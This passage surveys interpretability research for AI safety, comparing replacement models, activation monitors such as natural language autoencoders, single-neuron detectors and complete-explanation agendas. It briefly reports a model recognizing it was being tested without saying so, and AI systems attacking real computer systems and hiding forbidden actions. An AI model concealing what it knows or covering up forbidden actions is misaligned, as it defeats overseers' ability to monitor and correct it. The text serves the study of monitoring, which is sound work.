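An analyst can explain a single output with a local replacement model, whose error terms stop errors from accumulating on the prompt being analysed. Its weakness is that these terms account for a larger share of the explanation as the number of steps grows.

Monitors avoid accumulating error across layers because the original model computes every layer exactly and the monitor only reads the result. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to read activations this way. The first describes an activation vector in words, and the second rebuilds the vector from the description. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the reconstruction accurate. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed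 cases in which the model had recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported these findings. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so some may be wrong, but a wrong description doesn't affect the next one.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a single neuron can serve as a monitor without any training of its own. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

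A monitor's false alarms add up over the length of a text too. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of tokens, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one token in 9.5% of 1,000-token texts. It also can't show how the model arrived at the activation that the monitor reads, or how often the same thing would happen on other inputs.

### The case for and against complete explanations

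Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward this kind of practical tool. Its long-term aim had been to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now focuses on work that can help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

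The announcement gives several reasons, none of which is about errors that accumulate across layers. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to use in its monitors, though not yet as a main line of defense.

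Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure their progress.

*Returning to ARC*, by the Alignment Research Center's new executive director, argues for continuing with the more ambitious work. It estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. People might then have only months or years to find a replacement, in the middle of other emergencies, so someone should be preparing one now.

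The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. This is very likely to be right, according to the post, and mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they found. The second is that explaining a behavior isn't much harder than producing it, so a training process that can find the behavior could also find its explanation. The post's estimates are less than 50% for this second assumption being right and about 10% for ARC reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach fails, there is a good chance, according to the post, that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

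In the more optimistic *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units examined had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Results were similar in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

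If this is right, researchers could study the original network directly, with no reconstruction error carried from layer to layer. They would still have to leave most neurons out of any readable explanation, but *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites an encouraging result from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%.

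But we can know what each neuron does without knowing what they all do together. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLP blocks, so if the audit is representative, 33,000 to 66,000 of them remain unexplained. Verbal descriptions also predict neurons' activations only approximately, so using them to compute the model's output would again introduce a one-step error at each of its 64 layers.
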